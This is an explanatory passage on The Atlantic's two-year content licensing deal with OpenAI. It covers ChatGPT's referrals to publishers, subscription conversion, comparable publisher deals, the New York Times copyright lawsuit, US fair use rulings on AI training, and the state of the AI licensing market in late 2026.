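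ChatGPT's total referrals to websites jumped by 157 percent overnight on 7 May 2026, about three weeks before the partnership's two years ended, according to figures from the web analytics company Similarweb in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge* (Pachal, 2026). ChatGPT had begun to put links to companies' homepages in the text of its answers, where people are more likely to click on them. The share of its referrals that went to brand homepages rose from roughly 25 percent to 60 percent.

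For every 100 visits ChatGPT sent to websites before the change, it sent 257 afterwards. Homepage visits rose from 25 to about 154, and visits to all other pages rose from 75 to about 103, a gain of more than a third. Those other pages belong to shops, forums and reference sites as well as news sites, and the figures do not show how much of the gain went to publishers.

Pachal found that answers about current events still had their links at the bottom. OpenAI started rolling out advertising in ChatGPT on the same day, and he thinks the company made brand links more prominent so that it could use the clicks to train a system for ranking ads. If he is right, the largest known increase in ChatGPT's referrals had little to do with OpenAI's promises to publishers.

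Some publishers were losing search traffic. People Inc., a large American magazine company, reported that visits from Google search fell 40 percent over the year to mid-2026, according to Digiday. Rapid growth in ChatGPT referrals from a small base would not replace a loss of that size.

### What a ChatGPT visitor is worth

A publisher that depends on subscriptions can do well with few visitors if enough of them subscribe. The best evidence for this comes from the French newspaper Le Monde, which signed with OpenAI in March 2024 and insisted that ChatGPT cite it systematically, with links. Its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, said that visitors from ChatGPT became subscribers at 26 times the rate of visitors from Facebook and 260 times the rate of those from Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles. Search Engine Journal, which reported the claim, noted that he didn't give the actual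 rates or the number of visits.

Without those numbers, the multiples do not show how many subscriptions ChatGPT produced. If Discover sent Le Monde 260 visitors for each one from ChatGPT, the two would bring in the same number of subscribers. In *Readers Arriving from ChatGPT Convert 13 Times Better*, White (2026) relayed a lower multiple from Le Monde in November. The two claims may be compatible, since the multiple depends on which other visitors Le Monde compares ChatGPT's with.

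A high rate is plausible because someone who reads a chatbot's summary and still clicks through wants more than the summary, whereas someone scrolling through Discover may tap on a headline out of curiosity. But some ChatGPT visitors may have already been looking for Le Monde and would have subscribed through Google without ChatGPT, in which case the newspaper is counting subscriptions that ChatGPT did not cause.

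The Atlantic could benefit in the same way. Subscriptions supplied about 65 percent of its revenue, according to Media Operator's *The Atlantic Looks to More Profitable Events*. Its paywall also estimates whether each visitor is likely to subscribe, based partly on the site that sent them, and uses that estimate to determine whether they can read for free. The magazine could use that system to ask more visitors from ChatGPT to pay, if they proved likely to subscribe.

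### What Thompson says it has delivered

The Atlantic does not appear to have published the number of visits or subscriptions it gets from ChatGPT. Its total number of subscribers is a poor substitute, because the growth since the deal continued a rise that had begun earlier. Thompson told Masters of Scale that his team's paywall experiments began to work in the summer of 2023, almost a year before he signed with OpenAI. The team ran about 230 tests on the paywall and related offers in one year, and he credited this work with making the magazine profitable.

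In the same interview, Thompson stood by the deal but did not think AI companies had yet built a relationship with publishers that benefited both sides, as Google once had by sending them readers in return for indexing their work. He said one-time licensing fees did not amount to such a relationship.

He described several better arrangements. A chatbot could identify likely subscribers and show them a link to The Atlantic's subscription page. Subscribers could connect their accounts to ChatGPT and have it draw on the magazine in its answers. An AI company could share its revenue according to how much each publication contributed to an answer, which is how ProRata, where he is a board member, pays publishers. He said that none of the big AI companies had done any of these things and that he hoped one would within the next year.

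In September 2026 he told Kafka that publishers may need to find ways to make money from a web increasingly run by bots and agents, which would fetch articles on people's behalf. Such an agent could credit The Atlantic without sending it any readers.

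## How the deal compares with other publishers' deals and lawsuits

The Atlantic signed less than a year after OpenAI's first agreement with a major news organization. In July 2023 the Associated Press licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI and got access to the company's technology. That December Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, signed a deal that also let ChatGPT summarize its current articles, including paywalled ones, with links. Two weeks later The New York Times sued OpenAI and its main backer, Microsoft.

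OpenAI signed publishers quickly after that. Le Monde and the Spanish group Prisa agreed in March 2024, and the Financial Times in April. Dotdash Meredith, since renamed People Inc., and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, followed in May. The Atlantic and Vox Media signed a week after News Corp, followed by TIME in June and Condé Nast in August.

| Publisher | Announced | Length | Training | Display in ChatGPT | Reported price |
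|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | July 2023 | Not announced | Part of the archive | Not announced | Secret |
| Axel Springer | December 2023 | Three years | Yes | Summaries with links | Tens of millions of euros |
| Dotdash Meredith | May 2024 | Multi-year | Yes | Yes, with links | At least $16 million a year |
| News Corp | May 2024 | Five years | Yes | Yes | Up to $250 million or more in total |
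| The Atlantic | May 2024 | Two years | Yes | Yes, with links | Secret |
| Vox Media | May 2024 | Multi-year | Yes | Yes, with links | Secret |

The Atlantic's contract was ordinary in what it licensed and unusually short.

News Corp's price is almost no help in estimating The Atlantic's. It covers newspapers in the United States, Britain and Australia, and includes an unknown amount of credit for using OpenAI's technology. OpenAI may also have paid extra to avoid a lawsuit from a company that size. Rob Kelly, who keeps the count of 99 licensing deals, told The Media Copilot that licensing costs a publisher very little, so most of the fee is profit. News Corp's $50 million a year is modest beside its revenue, but Kelly argues that it could exceed what most of the company's publications earn. The Atlantic was only modestly profitable when it signed, so even a fee that was small beside its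 revenue could have made a large difference to its profit.

### The New York Times lawsuit

The Times accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT and other products. Its complaint included examples of OpenAI's model reproducing long passages nearly word for word. OpenAI answered that training is fair use and that the Times had used contrived prompts to get those passages.

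*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the case has grown since 2023, with the Times and the other news plaintiffs now claiming infringement of 10.8 million works. US law lets a copyright owner claim a set sum, usually at least $750, for each infringed work instead of proving its losses. If the plaintiffs won on every work, the minimum would be about $8.1 billion. The total could be far lower, because a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work, and OpenAI lists two orders from 2026 that narrowed the claims.

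Both sides have argued over whether Judge Sidney Stein should decide fair use without a trial, and he had not ruled by early November 2026. The US government supports OpenAI and told the court that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The news organizations replied that the technology companies want to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

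The lawsuit has also made internal documents public. Filings unsealed in September show that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, also reported Microsoft's finding that click-through rates to the Times and the Daily News were 83 to 93 percent lower in its Copilot chatbot than in ordinary Bing search. The plaintiffs chose these passages to help their case, and the click rates come from Copilot rather than ChatGPT. Still, Turley described the threat to publishers much as Jessica Lessin did when she advised them not to sign.

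The Times reported spending nearly $11 million on AI litigation in 2024 alone, which a company with The Atlantic's thin profits could hardly have matched. Kelly thinks the Times sued quickly because it had learned what its articles were worth from an earlier $100 million arrangement with Google.

### Thompson's hedge

Thompson told Patel that nobody knew how the courts would rule. If the Times won, every publisher could charge more for training, and if it lost, AI companies would have less reason to pay. By signing in 2024, The Atlantic could collect money before a ruling.

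To see why that could be sensible, suppose a year of training rights would be worth $10 million if the Times wins and $1 million if it loses, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average is $5.5 million. A publisher might still accept $4 million a year now, because it can't easily risk getting only $1 million. If the contract lasts only two years and the Times wins, the publisher can also ask for $10 million a year when it renews.

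The Atlantic could benefit from a Times victory without suing, because the Times would pay the lawyers and the precedent would help every publisher with something to license. Each publisher therefore had a good reason to leave the suing to someone else, though there would have been no case if they had all done so.

The two-year term was the deal's weakness because it ended in May 2026 with the fair use question still open, so The Atlantic could not use a ruling to negotiate new terms. Thompson had also said that prices were falling. News Corp's five-year deal runs to 2029, which protects its income if the Times loses its lawsuit but could leave it with a price set before the ruling if the Times wins.

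### Why publishers bargained separately

US antitrust law kept publishers from bargaining together because it treats agreements among competitors to fix prices or refuse to sell as a serious offence. Members of Congress proposed an exemption for news publishers dealing with technology platforms, but it never passed.

Danish publishers have a body that acts for them jointly, but this has not prevented a dispute. Tobitt lists the body among the organizations taking action against OpenAI.

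Even with an exemption, American publishers would have had to agree on how to divide the money. A chain of local newspapers might want payment per article because it publishes so many, while The Atlantic, which publishes far fewer, would want its reputation to count. Publishers with famous names, which OpenAI most wanted, were also the hardest to keep in a coalition, because they could expect better offers on their own than the group's average. If they left, the group would be worth less to OpenAI.

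### Whether a licence helps the Times

Thompson also argued that deals like his help the Times in court by proving that a market for licences exists. The argument rests on the fourth fair use factor, market harm.

A publisher can show two sorts of harm under the fourth fair use factor. Readers may use ChatGPT instead of subscribing, which is why Turley's remark matters, and the publisher may have lost the licence fee that OpenAI should have paid. Critics call the claim about lost fees circular because it assumes the publisher was entitled to a fee, which is what the court is supposed to decide. Anyone who relies on fair use has not paid for a licence, so if a missing fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

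The federal appeals court that covers New York addressed this problem in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). A Texaco scientist had photocopied articles from research journals. Publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearinghouse, so the court counted the unpaid fees as harm. It limited such claims to markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. This is the best precedent for Thompson's argument, since licences sold to OpenAI could help the Times show that a market exists, as the clearinghouse did for the journals.

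The same court set a limit in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), where a publisher had reproduced concert posters at small size in a history of the Grateful Dead. The court held that an owner can't claim lost fees for a transformative use, meaning one that gives the work a new purpose, even though the publisher had paid to use other images. Judge Stein has to follow both decisions. If he finds that training is transformative, The Atlantic's licence and OpenAI's other licences like it may be of little help to the Times.

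### What judges have said about AI training

Two federal judges in San Francisco rejected the lost-fee argument in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a chatbot on books was fair use and that copyright did not entitle authors to a market in training licences. He did not excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated copies, and that part of the case led to a $1.5 billion settlement, roughly $3,000 a book, which received final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic paid to end a piracy claim, so the $3,000 is not the price of training on a work.

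Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's ruling. He too thought counting lost training fees was circular. But he was much more worried about training itself, because a model can produce enough competing text to reduce sales of the human-written originals. He expected this argument, known as market dilution, to succeed in many cases. Meta won because the authors offered too little evidence of it.

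The federal appeals court in Philadelphia gave Thompson's argument its best support in September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a search engine for lawyers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, taking many of the legal questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. Ross used the memos to train its software to find the passages of a court opinion that answer a question. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for a three-judge panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use, because Ross had wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose.

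The parties disputed lost licence fees. Ross said no market for training on headnotes could exist because only Ross had ever used them that way, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters answered that Ross had asked for a licence, been refused, and paid a contractor instead. The court called the market "rapidly developing", as quoted by Mills, and noted that Thomson Reuters trained its own AI products on the headnotes. It did not require proof that anyone else had bought a licence.

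The Times has much stronger evidence of a market than Thomson Reuters had, because it can point to dozens of signed contracts. If Judge Stein adopted the same reasoning, The Atlantic's deal would help the Times, as Thompson predicted.

The New York judge may well not adopt this reasoning, and rulings from Philadelphia and San Francisco don't bind him. Mills's headline suggests that training is unlawful wherever a licensing market exists, which goes well beyond the decision. Ross's software only retrieved existing passages and wrote nothing new. The court called this use "minimally transformative at best", according to Jacobs (2026), in *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*. Alsup and Chhabria, by contrast, both found training a chatbot highly transformative. Lawyers disagree about how far the reasoning will spread. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson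 Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks it threatens companies like OpenAI, and Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, thinks the court damaged fair use.

The Atlantic's contract is also hard to use as evidence about training in particular, because OpenAI bought the rights to train on articles and to show them in ChatGPT together, and paid partly in credits. OpenAI could argue that most of the value came from the right to display current articles, which would fit Charlie Warzel's reporting about what the company wanted.

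Thompson's argument may turn out to be stronger for live retrieval than for training. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side in the Times case. It thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. An answer that repeats this morning's article serves much the same purpose as the article, so it is harder to call transformative. If a court agreed, contracts under which AI companies pay for retrieval would be good evidence of the fees that other publishers had lost.

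### The Atlantic's own lawsuit

In February 2025, nine months after signing with OpenAI, The Atlantic joined 13 other publishers in suing Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. The other plaintiffs included Vox Media, Condé Nast, Forbes, The Guardian and Politico.

The publishers accused Cohere of copying their articles for training and of giving users full copies or detailed summaries through live retrieval. They also brought a trademark claim, alleging that Cohere's model had invented articles and put the publishers' names on them. Beres had worried about the same problem with OpenAI on the day The Atlantic announced its partnership.

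In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused Cohere's request to throw out the trademark claim and the claim about summaries. She decided only that the claims could go forward, but the decision matters for The Atlantic's arrangement with OpenAI because a summary that follows an article closely enough could infringe copyright even if it does not copy it word for word. Besides paying lawyers, publishers in the suit must give Cohere their policies on using AI in their own newsrooms, under a magistrate judge's order reported in Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

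The Atlantic could sensibly license its articles to OpenAI and sue other AI companies that use them without paying. A licence is worth less to OpenAI if its competitors can take the same articles for free, so these lawsuits help protect the licence's price. News Corp has also sued Perplexity, an AI search company, while licensing its work to OpenAI. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025 without dropping its case against OpenAI.

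The Atlantic has at least one other AI licence, a 2024 agreement with ProRata, a revenue-sharing company whose board includes Thompson. Kelly said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, ProRata had not yet paid its publishers.

### The market in late 2026

Nearly all the deals publishers announced in 2024 included training. Kelly now finds that roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals focus on training, while payment for retrieval has become more common. He does not think AI companies have run out of material to train on. One likely reason for the shift is that a company can keep using a model after its training licence ends, but needs access to new articles every day to answer questions about the news. A publisher that licenses retrieval can withhold those articles if the company stops paying.

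Meta has become a major buyer of publishers' content. In December 2025 it signed seven multi-year deals with publishers including CNN, Fox News and People Inc., and it later signed a three-year deal with News Corp worth up to $50 million a year. Condé Nast has also signed, according to two unnamed people cited in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). News Corp's price suggests that the fall in prices Thompson described has not reached the largest publishers.

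Payment methods vary more than they used to. People Inc. says its deal gives Meta access to as much content as it wants for a flat rate, while Amazon pays Reach, the publisher of the Daily Mirror, according to use. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI adds a button to ChatGPT's answers that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote. Thompson has suggested that The Atlantic might want a similar button for subscriptions. ChatGPT now also carries advertising, but none of the terms he disclosed gives The Atlantic a share of that revenue.

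OpenAI renewed its deal with Future in December, which shows that OpenAI still considers some of its early partners worth keeping. Future owns TechRadar, whose software reviews ChatGPT cites heavily. David Buttle told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could likewise help Meta with shopping features. The Atlantic mostly publishes reporting and essays, which are harder to use for selling products, so it can't assume that OpenAI would value a renewal as highly.

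Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the weakest position. Large publishers have lawyers and small ones mainly want people to find them, but medium-sized ones have neither advantage. Tobitt counted about a dozen claims against OpenAI by June 2026. Suing has sometimes led to a deal. The Brazilian newspaper Folha, for example, ended its case by signing a commercial agreement with the company.

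Kelly expects the Times to do the same before OpenAI goes public, perhaps in return for a way to sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT. A settlement could give other publishers a model to copy, but it would not produce a ruling on fair use, and few of them have as much to sell as the Times.
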